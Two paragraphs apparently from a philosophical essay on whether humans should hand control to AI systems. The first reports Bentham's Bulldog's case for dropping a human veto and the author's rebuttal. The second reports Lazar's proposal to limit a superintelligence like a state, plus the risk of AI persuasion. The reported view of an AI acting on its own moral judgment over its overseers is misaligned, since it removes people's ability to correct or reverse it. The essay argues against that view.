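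Bentham's Bulldog would rather hand control to AI systems entirely than leave people in charge with AI advisers. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But we know Carlsen is better because he wins games, and nobody has a comparable record of an AI system's moral successes. Bentham's Bulldog also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through some legal process. A right to take back control is a kind of veto, and it is most valuable when people can't be sure that the AI systems judge better than they do.

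Lazar objects to giving a superintelligent system any demanding conception of moral truth to act on. He calls the result a "loving machine god" and thinks it should terrify anyone who doesn't share its idea of the good. He would treat such a system like a state, limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it couldn't reasonably reject. If the system had found an important moral truth that most people were unwilling to accept, these limits could stop it from acting on that truth. But as long as nobody can verify such a discovery, the limits would also protect people from a system that was confidently wrong. The system could still publish its argument, though people would need to find out whether good reasoning or skilled persuasion had convinced them.
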